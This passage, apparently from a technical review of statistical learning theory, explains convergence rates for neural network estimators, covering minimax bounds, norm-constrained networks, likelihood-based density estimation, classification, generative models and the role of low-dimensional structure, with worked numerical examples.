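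| 100 | n^(-1/26) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |

An ordinary parametric model needs ten times the data to cut the error tenfold, whatever the dimension. A neural network needs more because it must grow as the error shrinks, and the sample must grow by ten times the factor by which the network grows. Greater smoothness helps, but with a hundred inputs, β must be 50 before 100 times the data is enough. Faster rates for large d require structure in the truth or in the inputs beyond ordinary smoothness.

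### Why no estimator does better

The statistician Charles Stone established the minimax rate n^(-2β/(2β+d)) in 1982. Networks of any size, trained in any way, are subject to it too.

The proof divides the cube [0,1]^d into q^d equal cells and considers functions that have a small bump in some cells and none in the others. To keep the function β-smooth, each bump can be at most about q^(-β) high. Only the roughly n/q^d observations that fall in a cell carry information about its bump. If the noise has variance 1, their average has a standard error of √(q^d/n). Bumps become undetectable when their height is no larger than this, which happens at q = n^(1/(2β+d)). An estimator must then guess in a constant fraction of the cells, so its squared error is of order q^(-2β) = n^(-2β/(2β+d)).

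For β = 2, d = 4 and n = 10⁶, there are about 1,000 cells with about 1,000 observations each. The bumps are about 0.03 high, and the standard error of the average in each cell is about the same. The best network has as many parameters as there are cells, since both numbers equal the number of separate local features that a million noisy observations can determine.

Jiao and colleagues give a formal version that treats estimation as identification:

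1. Of the 2^(q^d) patterns of bumps, choose a large family in which any two patterns differ in a fixed fraction of the cells. The logarithm of the size of this family can still be of order q^d.
2. Any estimate identifies a pattern, namely the one whose function is closest to it. If this is the wrong pattern, the squared error is at least of order q^(-2β).
3. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, bounds the probability of a wrong identification from below by 1 − (I + log 2)/log J, where J is the number of patterns and I is the information that the data carry about the pattern.
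4. I is at most n times the average KL divergence between two candidates for one observation. Under Gaussian noise this divergence is proportional to the squared distance, so I is of order n·q^(-2β).
5. At the chosen q, both I and log J are of order q^d. Making the bumps lower by a constant factor keeps the ratio below one half, so every method errs with a probability that does not vanish as n grows.

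The lower bound assumes Gaussian noise and an input density that stays between two positive constants. Schmidt-Hieber also assumes Gaussian noise for his upper bound, so the two bounds match up to logarithmic factors when, for example, the inputs are uniformly distributed. Jiao and colleagues assume bounded noise for their upper bound, so only the exponents are comparable. The lower bound applies to the hardest β-smooth function, and a particular true function may be much easier to estimate.

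Schmidt-Hieber also uses the minimax rate to derive a limit on approximation. If networks with very few non-zero weights could approximate every β-smooth function accurately, fitting them would give an error rate faster than the minimax rate, which is impossible. Up to logarithmic factors, this limit matches the one from the VC dimension.

### Bounds that limit the weights instead of their number

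With a million observations, balancing approximation error against sampling error gave a network of about 1,000 parameters. AlexNet has 50 parameters per observation (N/n = 50), so a bound of order N/n is too large to be informative about its error. *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k neural networks* (2023) notes the same limitation in earlier proofs of the optimal rate, where the network that achieves the rate is always under-parameterised. The alternative is to limit the size of the weights and allow any width.

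Rademacher complexity is the usual tool for bounding the gap between population and sample averages over a function class. It measures how well the class can fit random noise. Each sample point gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and the complexity is the average, over the signs, of the best correlation any function in the class achieves with them. Twice this value bounds the expected largest gap over the class.

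Linear functions show why width need not matter. Suppose f(x) = w·x, where w has length at most K and the inputs have length at most 1. The best w points in the direction of the signed average of the inputs, so the complexity is K times the length of that average, or at most K/√n on average. The number of coordinates does not appear. For deep ReLU networks, Jiao and colleagues quote the bound

2K√(L + 2 + log(d + 1))/√n,

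where K limits the product of the layers' norms, each being the largest sum of absolute values in a row of the layer's weight matrix, extended to include its constants. The proof removes one layer at a time, and the width never enters.

This bound cannot be improved much for the whole class, because norm-limited networks include linear functions with slopes proportional to K, whose complexity is of order K/√n. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* uses this fact to prove a lower bound on the complexity for many activation functions.

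To obtain a rate, Jiao and colleagues combine the bound with a squared approximation error of order K^(-2β/(d+1)). Balancing this against K/√n gives K = n^((d+1)/(2(d+1+2β))) and a squared error of order

n^(-β/(d+1+2β)).

This holds at every width above a threshold, but the exponent is less than half the optimal one. In the example, K is about 46 and the squared error is about 0.046. Reducing the squared error to 0.001 would take about 3 × 10¹³ observations instead of a million.

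Two things make this rate slow. It uses the uniform gap G over the whole class, which gives 1/√n instead of 1/n, and the approximation error falls slowly in K. Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, avoid both problems for networks with one hidden layer. They limit the sum over units of |aᵢ|·‖wᵢ‖, where aᵢ is the output weight of unit i and wᵢ its vector of input weights and constant. Then they measure complexity only among functions whose root-mean-square value on the sample is at most δ. Up to logarithms this local complexity is at most of order

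δ^(3/(d+3)) · K^(d/(d+3)) / √n,

with no dependence on the width. At δ = K it reduces to the global K/√n, and for smaller δ it is smaller. The statistical error is δ² at the point where the local complexity equals δ², which gives

δ² ≈ n^(-(d+3)/(2d+3)) · K^(2d/(2d+3)).

Balancing the sampling error against a sharper approximation bound, K^(-4β/(d+3−2β)) in squared error, gives the minimax rate n^(-2β/(2β+d)), up to a logarithmic factor, for all β < (d + 3)/2. In the example, K is about 13, both terms are about 0.001, and the network can have any width above a threshold on the order of 1,000 units.

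The table below compares the bounds for β = 2, d = 4 and n = 10⁶, ignoring constants and logarithms. The row with Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of squared weights in each layer) uses the bound from *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* for a target without compositional structure.

| Networks | What the class limits | Statistical argument | Squared error |
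|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | Number of parameters | Uniform gap | 0.01 |
| Deep | Number of parameters | Localised | 0.001 |
| Deep | Product of row-sum norms | Uniform gap | 0.046 |
| Deep | Product of Frobenius norms | Uniform gap | 0.30 |
| One hidden layer | Sum of unit norms | Uniform gap | 0.0066 |
| One hidden layer | Sum of unit norms | Localised | 0.001 |

The weak convergence rates for deep norm-constrained networks may be due more to the proofs than to the networks themselves. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* notes that neither its approximation bound nor its statistical bound is known to be sharp, and that localised bounds for such deep networks remain largely open.

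Yang and Zhou's result also covers the common training objective with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input weights w by a positive number and dividing its output weight a by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Among all such rescalings, the smallest value of (a² + ‖w‖²)/2 is |a|·‖w‖. Weight decay therefore has essentially the same solutions as penalising the sum of |a|·‖w‖ over the units. With a suitable penalty strength, the minimiser of the penalised objective attains the same rate.

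The condition β < (d + 3)/2 matters because smoother functions already belong to the class with a fixed K. For these functions, the theorem gives the rate n^(-(d+3)/(2d+3)). This rate is optimal for the larger class of all functions that infinitely wide networks of bounded norm can represent, but it is slower than the best rate for the smoother functions alone.

A numerical experiment by Jiao and colleagues suggests why norms may describe trained networks better than parameter counts. They trained tanh networks with two hidden layers to solve a differential equation on a square, with no limit on the weights, and repeated each run from ten random starting points. As the width rose from 16 to 512, the number of parameters grew 785-fold, but the median product of norms grew only 3.8-fold, and the median relative error fell from 1.3% to 0.1%. The experiment covered one smooth two-dimensional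 problem with noiseless data, so it does not show that norms stay small when a network fits noisy labels. The theorems also require a norm limit fixed in advance for the whole class, whereas the experiment measured the norms of networks after training.

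## Convergence rates for likelihood-based estimators

The fast rates of the previous section assume a bounded loss, but the negative log-likelihood is unbounded in both directions. It is infinite when a network assigns zero probability to an observation, and it can approach minus infinity when a network concentrates its density around a single observation. Theorems on maximum likelihood therefore measure error by the Hellinger distance and limit how concentrated the densities in the sieve can be.

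### Why a high likelihood implies a small Hellinger distance

Compare the true density p₀ with another density p. Under the truth, √(p/p₀) has expected value ∫√(p·p₀) = 1 − h²/2, even if p is enormous or zero at some points. The product of n such ratios, one for each independent observation, has expected value (1 − h²/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nh²/2). A non-negative quantity exceeds a threshold with probability at most its mean divided by the threshold (Markov's inequality). Hence

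P(average log-likelihood of p ≥ average log-likelihood of p₀ − t) ≤ exp(−n(h² − t)/2).

If h² = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the chance that p comes within 0.005 of the truth is at most e⁻²⁵, or about 10⁻¹¹.

Suppose the class contains M densities, including the truth. The sum of these probabilities over all densities with h² above 8·log M/n is at most 1/M. So with probability at least 1 − 1/M, the maximiser has h² ≤ 8·log M/n. This is the same log M/n rate as for least squares, but it doesn't require the loss to be bounded. The same guarantee holds for every density in the class whose average log-likelihood is at most 4·log M/n below that of the truth, so the maximisation need not be exact.

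### Likelihoods without a maximum

Suppose a network predicts both the mean μ(x) and the standard deviation s(x) of a Gaussian response. Each observation adds

−log s(X) − (Y − μ(X))²/(2s(X)²) − ½ log(2π)

to the log-likelihood. Let μ pass exactly through one observation, and let s shrink towards zero in a tiny neighbourhood of it. That observation's term grows by log 10 ≈ 2.3 with every tenfold cut in s, while the other terms stay the same. The likelihood has no upper limit, so no global maximiser exists. With one variance shared by all inputs, the same thing happens if the network interpolates the data, because every residual is then zero.

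A similar problem arises with generative models. *Minimax optimal density estimation using a shallow generative model* (Kwon and Chae, 2023) studies the model X = g(Z) + noise, where Z is uniform on [0,1], g is a network and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The density of X is an average of Gaussians centred on the values of g. If g can equal each of the n data points on a fraction 1/n of the interval, the density at every observation is at least (1/n)(2πσ²)^(−d/2), which goes to infinity as σ goes to zero.

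Their remedy is to maximise the likelihood only over σ between n^(−1/(2β+d)) and 1. For β = 2, d = 4 and a million observations, the lower limit is 0.18. The limit can also be set lower, at a higher power of 1/n, because the complexity of the class depends on the limit only through a logarithm.

### The Wong–Shen theorem

In 1995 Wing Hung Wong and Xiaotong Shen extended the probability argument to infinite classes that need not contain the true distribution. The bound by Tian and Shen described earlier, which has terms for approximation, complexity and the tolerance ε, is a version of Wong and Shen's result.

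Brackets measure the complexity. A bracket consists of a lower function, an upper function and all densities between them. Its width is the root of ∫(√upper − √lower)². The bracketing entropy H(u) is the logarithm of the smallest number of brackets of width u that together contain every density in the sieve. An ordinary covering is not enough for this argument, because two densities can be close in Hellinger distance and still differ enormously at one observation. The upper function of a bracket caps the likelihood of everything inside it on every possible sample. The theorem asks for a radius e such that, for every t from e to √2,

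∫ √H(u/C₁) du ≤ C₂·√n·t²,

with u running from t²/256 to √2·t. For a network with N parameters, H(u) is typically about N·log(1/u), and the left side is about t√(N·log(1/t)). This gives e² ≈ N·log n/n, the familiar N/n with an extra logarithm.

The approximation condition is one-sided. For some g in the sieve, the quantity

ρ = 2 ∫ p₀·(√(p₀/g) − 1)

must be small. Markov's inequality explains this choice too. The truth's average log-likelihood exceeds that of g by more than 2ρ with probability at most exp(−nρ/2), so a small ρ guarantees that the sieve contains a density with a competitive likelihood. For a fair coin and g = 0.6, ρ is 0.031, compared with 0.020 for the KL divergence and 0.010 for h². For g = 1, ρ is infinite.

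Let A be the worst-case squared Hellinger distance from the truth to the nearest member of the sieve. If ρ is never more than a constant multiple of A, the theorem gives

expected h² ≤ C·(A + e² + ε).

Balancing A against e² then gives a rate in n, as for least squares.

### How close to the maximum training must get

As in regression, ε must shrink at least as fast as the error rate. Kwon and Chae's theorem requires the average log-likelihood to fall short of its maximum by at most 1/48 of the squared Hellinger rate. With a million observations and a squared rate of 0.001, ignoring logarithms, the permitted shortfall is about 0.00002 per observation, or 21 in total.

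In an ordinary parametric model with 1,000 parameters, the total log-likelihood of the maximum likelihood estimate is about 500 higher than that of the true distribution. By this standard, a trained network of that size would have to achieve about 96% of that excess, which comes entirely from fitting noise.

The requirement is sufficient but not necessary, because the probability argument compares the fitted density with the truth, or with its approximation g, and never uses the maximum itself. A network in the sieve that matches the likelihood of g therefore has the same guarantee up to constants. The network must still belong to a class with small entropy, because matching the likelihood of the truth is little evidence of accuracy for a network that is free to interpolate.

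Neither version of the condition is easy to check. We cannot tell from the training loss how far away the global maximum is when the loss is not convex, and we know the likelihood of the truth only in simulations.

Other theorems set the tolerance differently. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber require the expected shortfall to be at most a constant times the convergence rate. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (Martinez, Tang and Lin, 2026) allows a shortfall of one sixth of the squared Hellinger rate, but in the sum of the log-likelihoods. Taken literally, this is n times as strict as the same bound on the average, and probably stricter than the proof needs.

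### Maximising over a whole smoothness class

Maximising the likelihood over all β-smooth densities would avoid the need to choose a network size. The entropy of this class at scale u is of order u^(−d/β), so the integrand in the Wong–Shen condition is of order u^(−d/(2β)). If d < 2β, the integral converges at zero, and the condition gives the minimax rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

If d > 2β, the smallest scales dominate the integral, and its lower limit determines the result. The condition then gives only e² ≈ n^(−β/d). For β = 2, d = 10 and a million observations, this is 0.063, compared with 0.019 at the minimax rate, ignoring constants. In 1993 Lucien Birgé and Pascal Massart showed that this loss can be real, not just a weakness of the proof, by constructing classes with this entropy on which the maximiser converges more slowly than the minimax rate. Such a class contains so many small, fine-scale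 variations that the maximiser can use them to fit the noise.

A sieve of networks avoids the problem because its entropy grows only logarithmically as u shrinks, in any dimension. The maximiser over a restricted class can therefore be a better estimator than the maximiser over the class that contains the truth.

### Neural differential equations

Marzouk, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution learning via neural differential equations*, prove a theorem of each kind for the same model. A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) describes a distribution by moving points. A function f gives the velocity at each position and time, and each point x travels from time 0 to time 1 according to dX/dt = f(X, t), arriving at T(x). If the arrival points have a known reference density r, the density of the data is

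p(x) = r(T(x))·det ∇T(x),

where the determinant measures how much the flow stretches volume near x. Unlike many generative models, this one has a likelihood that can be computed directly.

The analysis assumes that the true density on the cube [0,1]^d has k continuous derivatives and a positive lower bound. Multiplying the j-th component of the velocity by x_j(1 − x_j) keeps points inside the cube. The networks use squared ReLU units, which have continuous first derivatives. A fixed bound on the velocity's derivatives keeps every density in the class between two positive constants, so likelihood ratios stay bounded.

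For the maximiser over all k-smooth velocity fields, their theorem requires k > d/2 + 3/2. This is the same as d + 1 < 2(k − 1), the condition for avoiding the Birgé–Massart problem with a (k − 1)-smooth function of d + 1 variables. For networks of fixed depth with about n^((d+1)/(d+1+2(k−1))) parameters, the condition disappears. The expected squared Hellinger distance is at most a constant times

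n^(−2(k−1)/(d+1+2(k−1)))·log n.

With k = 2 and d = 4, the power of n is n^(−2/7), or 0.019 at a million observations, compared with 0.001 for the minimax rate. The extra dimension in the rate is time. The rate also loses a derivative because the likelihood depends on the velocity's derivatives as well as its values. Infinitely many velocity fields carry the points to the same destinations and so have the same likelihood. Marzouk and colleagues suggest that penalties favouring regular or straight trajectories might remove the extra dimension.

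Their estimator is the exact maximiser. They call computational guarantees for training neural ODEs "quite open".

### Classification

In classification the likelihood cannot exceed 1, so large density values are not a concern. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber keep the KL divergence finite by capping the logarithm inside it at a threshold B. For B = 2, the capped divergence lies between the squared Hellinger distance h² and about 5.4·h², so the two agree up to a constant factor.

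The rate depends on how often the true class probabilities are close to zero. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber assume that, for every class, the share of inputs where its probability is at most t is no more than a constant times t^α. Every problem satisfies this with α = 0. An error of size 1/M in estimating a probability p adds about (1/M)²/p to the KL divergence, which is about 1/M² if p is moderate but about 1/M if p is near 1/M. Since the share of inputs with such small probabilities is at most of order M^(−α), the approximation error is about M^(−(1+α)), up to logarithms.

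Combining this with the statistical error of a sparse deep ReLU network gives the rate

n^(−(1+α)β/((1+α)β+d)), for α between 0 and 1.

| α | Rate for β = 2, d = 4 | Value at n = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−1/3) | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | n^(−3/7) | 0.0027 |
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 0.001 |

Convergence is slower when the probabilities are near 0 or 1, even though labels are easiest to predict there. Cross-entropy measures how accurate the probabilities are, and an error of a given size increases it more when the true probability is small. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber point out that image labels are often almost certain given the image, which puts many real problems near the slow end of the table.

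Yara and Terada (2024), in *Nonparametric Logistic Regression with Deep Learning*, bound the squared Hellinger distance directly, without assuming a lower bound on the true probabilities. They only need the sieve to contain a network whose class probabilities are never below a fixed fraction of the true ones, and they choose the sieve to ensure this. For β-smooth probabilities, their rate is n^(−β/(β+d)), up to logarithms. They prove that this rate is nearly minimax, so its slowness is not a weakness of their method.

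An example shows why no method does better. Suppose that β = 2 and d = 4, that the cube is divided into 10,000 cells, and that a rare class has probability zero except for bumps of height 0.01 in some cells. With a million observations, each cell contains about 100, so a cell with a bump has about one label of the rare class on average, and often none. Missing the bump adds about (√0.01)² = 0.01 to the squared Hellinger distance in that cell. At a base probability of one half, missing a bump of the same height would add only about 0.0001.

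The theorem of Yara and Terada also covers dense networks, in which most weights may be non-zero, whereas Bos and Schmidt-Hieber require sparsity. The constants are large in both settings. The bound of Bos and Schmidt-Hieber grows as a power of the number of classes K, with exponent 2.5 when β = 2, d = 4 and α = 1. With 1,000 classes, this factor alone is about 3 × 10⁷, so the bound is uninformative at a million observations.

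### Generative models and data near low-dimensional sets

Kwon and Chae prove that a generator g with one input and one hidden layer can estimate a β-smooth density at the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors. The hidden layer has about n^(d/(2β+d)) units, which is 1,000 when β = 2, d = 4 and n = 10⁶. The proof approximates the density by a mixture of normal distributions, and g jumps from one component to the next as its input Z increases from 0 to 1.

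The jumps must be steep, so the theorem allows weights of up to about 10¹¹ in this example. For a density with Gaussian tails, the bound on the squared Hellinger distance also contains the factor (log n)²⁹, about 10³³ at a million observations, so it is informative only for extremely large samples. Variational autoencoders fit such models by maximising a lower bound on the log-likelihood, which adds another gap between the trained model and the maximum likelihood estimator.

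High-dimensional data often lie close to a curve, a surface or another low-dimensional set. If the noise around that set vanishes, the distribution has no density, and Hellinger distance can fail to reflect how close two distributions are. Point masses at 0 and 0.01, like any two distinct point masses, have h² = 2, the largest possible value. Researchers therefore use the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. For these two point masses it is 0.01.

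Chae (2022), in *Rates of convergence for nonparametric estimation of singular distributions*, quotes a rate for likelihood that Chae and co-authors had proved earlier. Let the generator have smoothness β and effective input dimension t, and let σ₀ be the noise in the data. Their estimator first adds artificial noise of size σ to the data, because without it the maximiser can fail to converge. A sieve maximum likelihood estimator then reaches a Wasserstein error of

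n^(−β/(2(β+t))) + σ₀, up to logarithms.

The exponent follows from a balance:

1. A generator that is wrong by δ shifts the blurred data by δ, which produces a Hellinger distance of about δ/(2σ).
2. Accuracy δ takes about δ^(−t/β) parameters, so the squared statistical error is about δ^(−t/β)/n.
3. Balancing these gives a Hellinger distance of about n^(−β/(2β+t))·σ^(−t/(2β+t)).
4. The blur adds about σ to the Wasserstein error. Setting σ equal to the Hellinger distance gives σ = n^(−β/(2(β+t))).

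For β = 2, t = 4 and a million observations, the best blur is 0.1, and so is the resulting error.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) use a class of test functions, the discriminators, instead of the likelihood. They choose a generator whose samples the discriminators have difficulty distinguishing from the data. Chae proves that an estimator of this type achieves the rate n^(−β/(2β+t)) + σ₀, and that no method can beat n^(−β/(2β+t−2)) in the worst case.

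| Result, with β = 2, t = 4 and negligible noise | Rate | Error at n = 10⁶ | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, upper bound | n^(−1/6) | 0.1 | 64 times |
| GAN-type estimator, upper bound | n^(−1/4) | 0.032 | 16 times |
| Any method, lower bound | n^(−1/3) | 0.01 | 8 times |

The faster rate does not prove that GANs are better than likelihood methods. The likelihood rate is only an upper bound, although Chae argues from classical theory that a better one is unlikely. The comparison is also between two idealised estimators. The GAN's discriminators are an artificial class built for the proof, not neural networks, and nobody can compute the resulting estimator in practice.

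Martinez and colleagues extend the likelihood result to data near strata, which are sets of different dimensions that may cross, such as a curve passing through a surface. Their sieve is a mixture of networks in which small routing networks assign each random input to one of the other networks.

The stratum with the largest ratio of dimension to generator smoothness determines the convergence rate. With smoothness 2 and artificial noise, a curve alone would give an error of about 0.01 at a million observations, but adding a four-dimensional stratum raises the error to about 0.1, even if only a small fixed share of the data lies near it. Where strata cross, a nearby point may have no unique closest point on the set. The usual proof fails there, so Martinez and colleagues remove a small neighbourhood of each crossing and bound its contribution separately. They study only the estimator's statistical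 convergence, not its optimisation.

### Looped networks

Tian and Shen apply the Wong–Shen theorem to networks that use the same block of weights T times in a row. If the block and the input and output layers have B parameters in total, the squared Hellinger error is at most of order

(BT)^(−2β/d) + BT/n,

up to logarithms. The product BT plays the part that the parameter count N played for ordinary networks. For a fixed, sufficiently large B, one can let T grow as n^(d/(2β+d)) and attain the minimax rate without adding a single parameter. In the example with β = 2, d = 4 and a million observations, T is about 1,000 before logarithmic factors.

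Repeating the block saves memory but does not reduce the amount of data needed, because it raises the statistical error as much as adding new blocks would. The construction also encodes information about the target in the weights and uses the loop to decode it, much as Yarotsky's very deep networks do.

An ordinary network with at most B parameters has a worst-case error of at least about (B²·log(eB))^(−2β/d), whatever its width and depth. It therefore cannot match the looped network as n goes to infinity, though the difference may not appear at practical sample sizes. With B = 100 and the same β and d, this lower bound is about 0.00002, ignoring constants, and the minimax error falls below it only after about three billion observations.

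### One parameter of interest beside a network

Sometimes a single number matters more than the function the network estimates. In *Neural Frailty Machine*, Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) model the time until an event, such as a death, using maximum likelihood to fit neural networks and a parameter θ together. The networks describe how the risk depends on time and on a person's characteristics, and θ describes how much people differ in unrecorded ways.

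A simpler case shows what accuracy θ can reach. In the partially linear model

Y = θD + g(X) + ξ,

D might be the dose of a drug, X the patient's characteristics and ξ noise. The goal is to estimate θ with an error of order n^(−1/2), as in ordinary regression, which is about 0.001 with a million observations. A network cannot estimate g nearly as accurately. With the same number of observations, β = 2 and d = 4, its root-mean-square error is about 0.03.

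The way out is to arrange the estimate so that errors in the networks enter only as products. Let m(x) be the average of D given X = x, and ℓ(x) the average of Y given X = x. Averaging the model over D and ξ at a given x gives ℓ = θm + g, and subtracting this from the model gives

Y − ℓ(X) = θ·(D − m(X)) + ξ.

The estimator therefore fits two networks, one for ℓ and one for m, and regresses the residuals of Y on the residuals of D. Let b be the error in ℓ and a the error in m. If the networks are fitted on a separate part of the data, every term with only one error factor, a or b, averages to nearly zero. The remaining error in θ is proportional to the average of a·b − θa², which is of order n^(−1/2) if both errors are of order n^(−1/4).

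The usual confidence intervals are valid only if the remaining error is smaller than the sampling error of θ, so the networks' errors must fall strictly faster than n^(−1/4). Yara and Terada cite this requirement for double machine learning, a general method of this type that Victor Chernozhukov and others published in 2018.

At the minimax rate, a network's squared error is n^(−2β/(2β+d)), which falls faster than n^(−1/2) only if d < 2β. When β = 2 and d = 4, the two rates are equal, so the condition just fails. With the same β and a million observations, the squared error is about 0.0004 for d = 3, below the target of n^(−1/2) = 0.001. For d = 10 it is about 0.019, and the resulting bias in θ could be many times its standard error.

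If D is a binary treatment, m(x) is the probability of treatment, and a classification network estimates it. With no lower bound on this probability, the rate of Yara and Terada is n^(−β/(β+d)), which is faster than n^(−1/2) only if β > d. Studies of treatment effects usually assume that the probability stays away from 0 and 1, and the condition is then again d < 2β.

Fitting θ and g jointly by maximum likelihood requires much more precise training. If θ moves by a small amount s and g moves by −s·m to compensate, the average log-likelihood falls by only s²·E(D − m(X))²/(2v), where v is the noise variance. When v and E(D − m(X))² are both 1, a shortfall of ε therefore allows an error of √(2ε) in θ. Keeping this error below 0.001 requires ε below 0.0000005, so with a million observations the total log-likelihood must be within half a unit of its maximum. That is about forty times as strict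 as the tolerance of Kwon and Chae in the earlier example. The regression on residuals does not need this precision, because it depends only on how accurately the two networks predict, however they were trained.

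## Data structure that weakens the dependence on dimension

In every rate so far, the dimension d enters through the number of cells, about ε^(−d/β), that a network needs to approximate a β-smooth function to accuracy ε. Assumptions that lower this number improve the rate. Some restrict the true function, and others restrict where the inputs lie.

### Functions built from functions of few variables

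Schmidt-Hieber assumes that the truth is a composition f₀ = g_q ∘ … ∘ g₀, in which each component of g_i is a β_i-smooth function of at most t_i variables. Benedikt Bauer and Michael Kohler proved a similar theorem for networks with smooth, S-shaped units. Only the approximation step of the proof changes:

1. A small network approximates each component separately. With N parameters its error is about N^(−β_i/t_i), because it has only t_i inputs.
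2. The outputs of one small network become the inputs of the next. A ReLU unit passes a positive number on unchanged, so extra layers can line up networks of different depths.
3. Errors in early components pass through the later ones. A later component with bounded slope multiplies an error by at most a constant, but one that is only γ-smooth, with γ < 1, can turn an error of δ into δ^γ. A square root (γ = ½) can turn 0.0001 into 0.01.

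Because of step 3, the effective smoothness β_i* is the product of β_i and the factors min(β_ℓ, 1) for all later components ℓ. The squared error then falls at the slowest of the rates n^(−2β_i*/(2β_i* + t_i)) over all components i, up to logarithmic factors.

Take a function of a hundred variables that is a sum over 50 pairs,

f₀(x) = f₁(x₁, x₂) + f₂(x₃, x₄) + … + f₅₀(x₉₉, x₁₀₀),

with β = 2 for every term. The last layer of a network adds exactly, so only the two-variable functions limit the rate. The exponent is 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3, instead of 1/26 for a general 2-smooth function of a hundred variables. At a million observations, n^(−2/3) is 0.0001 and n^(−1/26) is 0.59. Halving the error takes 2.8 times as much data instead of 67 million times as much. No estimator can improve on the exponent 2/3, since a single function of two variables already belongs to the class.

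The constant still depends on d. With n = 10^6, each term needs about n^(1/3) = 100 parameters, so 50 terms need 5,000 and have a sampling error of about 0.005. With d = 100, a sum over all 4,950 pairs of variables would need 495,000 parameters and have a sampling error of about 0.5.

The estimator does not require knowing in advance which variables belong together, because the global maximiser in effect compares all the pairings at once. There are about 3 × 10⁷⁸ ways to split a hundred variables into pairs, but choosing among M candidates adds error of order log M/n, which is only about 0.0002 here.

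The proven constants can be far worse than this calculation suggests. Jiao, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds*, warn that the constants in both theorems may grow exponentially with d. They also cite Ghorbani and others, who found that Schmidt-Hieber's proof technique needs n of order d^d for sums of one-variable functions, which is of order 10²⁰⁰ observations when d = 100.

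### Why wavelets and other linear methods miss the structure

A wavelet is a short oscillation at a particular place and scale. In d dimensions, a wavelet estimator writes the unknown function as a weighted sum of products of d one-variable wavelets and estimates each weight by a sample average. Schmidt-Hieber analyzes this estimator on functions of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h is α-smooth with α ≤ 1. Neural networks reach the error rate n^(−2α/(2α+1)) on these functions, up to logarithmic factors, because h has only one input.

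The wavelet estimator cannot do so. Keeping a coefficient adds a variance of at least 1/n, and dropping it adds its square. At scale j, where the wavelets have width about 2^(−j), there are about 2^(jd) products. Schmidt-Hieber constructs an h for which a fixed fraction of them have coefficients of the same size, 2^(−j(2α+d)/2). If j is such that the squared coefficient equals 1/n, each one costs 1/n whether the estimator keeps it or not, and the total is

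2^(jd)/n = n^(−2α/(2α+d)).

For α = 1 and d = 100, this rate is 0.76 at a million observations, while the network rate is 0.0001. The function varies in only one direction, but that direction is oblique to every axis, so its detail spreads over the whole basis.

A wavelet basis aligned with the axes can also exploit the structure of a sum of terms that each depend on two coordinates, because any wavelet product that oscillates in three or more coordinates has a coefficient of zero for such a sum. The separation between neural networks and wavelet methods comes from features that a method would have to learn from the data, such as an unknown direction.

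A more general argument covers every linear estimator, meaning one whose prediction is a weighted sum Σ wᵢ(x)Yᵢ, with weights that may depend on the inputs but not on the responses. *Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness* (2019) points out that kernel ridge regression, which fits a penalised sum of similarity functions centred on the data, has this form. *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning* (2019) uses convexity to explain why such methods fall short:

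- The expected squared error of a linear estimator is a squared bias plus a variance.
- The bias is linear in the true function, so its square is convex, and the variance does not depend on the true function at all.
- If the true function is an average of several functions, the error is therefore at most the largest of their individual errors.

A linear estimator that does well on a whole class must do equally well on its convex hull, the set of all averages of its members. The best linear rate for the class is therefore no faster than the minimax rate for the hull. The hull can be much larger than the class, because an average of functions that each vary along one direction can vary along many. For the functions that *Benefit of deep learning with non-convex noisy gradient descent* (2020) studies, this limit on linear estimators approaches the slow rate 1/√n in high dimensions.

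In the example with 50 unknown pairs, the hull contains only sums over all 4,950 pairs. Linear methods therefore lose a constant factor of about 100 but keep the exponent 2/3.

### Inputs on or near a low-dimensional set

An image of 784 pixels is a point in a 784-dimensional cube, but real images occupy very little of that cube. Prediction error counts only at inputs that occur, so the network need not be accurate elsewhere. A grid with spacing 1/q has q^d cells, but the data may touch only about q^(d*) of them, where d* is the Minkowski dimension of the set on which the inputs lie. This equals the ordinary dimension for a smooth surface and is also defined for fractals. Replacing q^d by q^(d*) in the parameter count gives the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d*)).

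Ryumei Nakada and Masaaki Imaizumi proved this rate for every exponent slightly above the Minkowski dimension, with a constant that Jiao and colleagues estimate to be of order 5^d or more. For inputs exactly on a smooth manifold (a curved surface of dimension d*), the 2021 paper reduces the dependence on d to a linear factor. Its proof covers the manifold with nearly flat pieces, projects each piece onto d* coordinates, approximates f₀ there and blends the approximations. The projections are linear, so a ReLU network can compute them exactly.

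The number of pieces is about S·(6/τ)^(d*), where S is the manifold's area and τ is its reach. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a unique closest point on it. A manifold that curves sharply or nearly touches itself has a small reach. With τ = ½ and d* = 10, (6/τ)^(d*) is about 6 × 10¹⁰, and the error bound contains the square of this factor.

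The same paper quotes estimates between 9 and 43 for the intrinsic dimension of three standard image collections, among them MNIST (784 pixels) and ImageNet (150,528 pixel values). With β = 2, and ignoring constants, the error rate varies greatly across this range.

| Dimension in the exponent | Squared error at n = 10⁶ | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.014 | 9.5 times |
| 43 | 0.31 | 3,400 times |
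| 784 | 0.93 | 2 × 10⁵⁹ times |

Real data rarely lie exactly on a surface. If the inputs fill even a thin tube around the manifold, their support has dimension d. Jiao and colleagues handle this case with a random projection onto a moderate number of coordinates, which nearly preserves distances. The dimension in the exponent becomes a constant times d*·log(d/δ)/δ², where δ is the allowed distortion. With d* = 10, d = 784 and δ = ½, this is about 290 before the constant, so the guarantee is weak. The tube must also become thinner as the network grows. In their review, Jiao and colleagues list removing the remaining dependence on d from this construction as an open problem.

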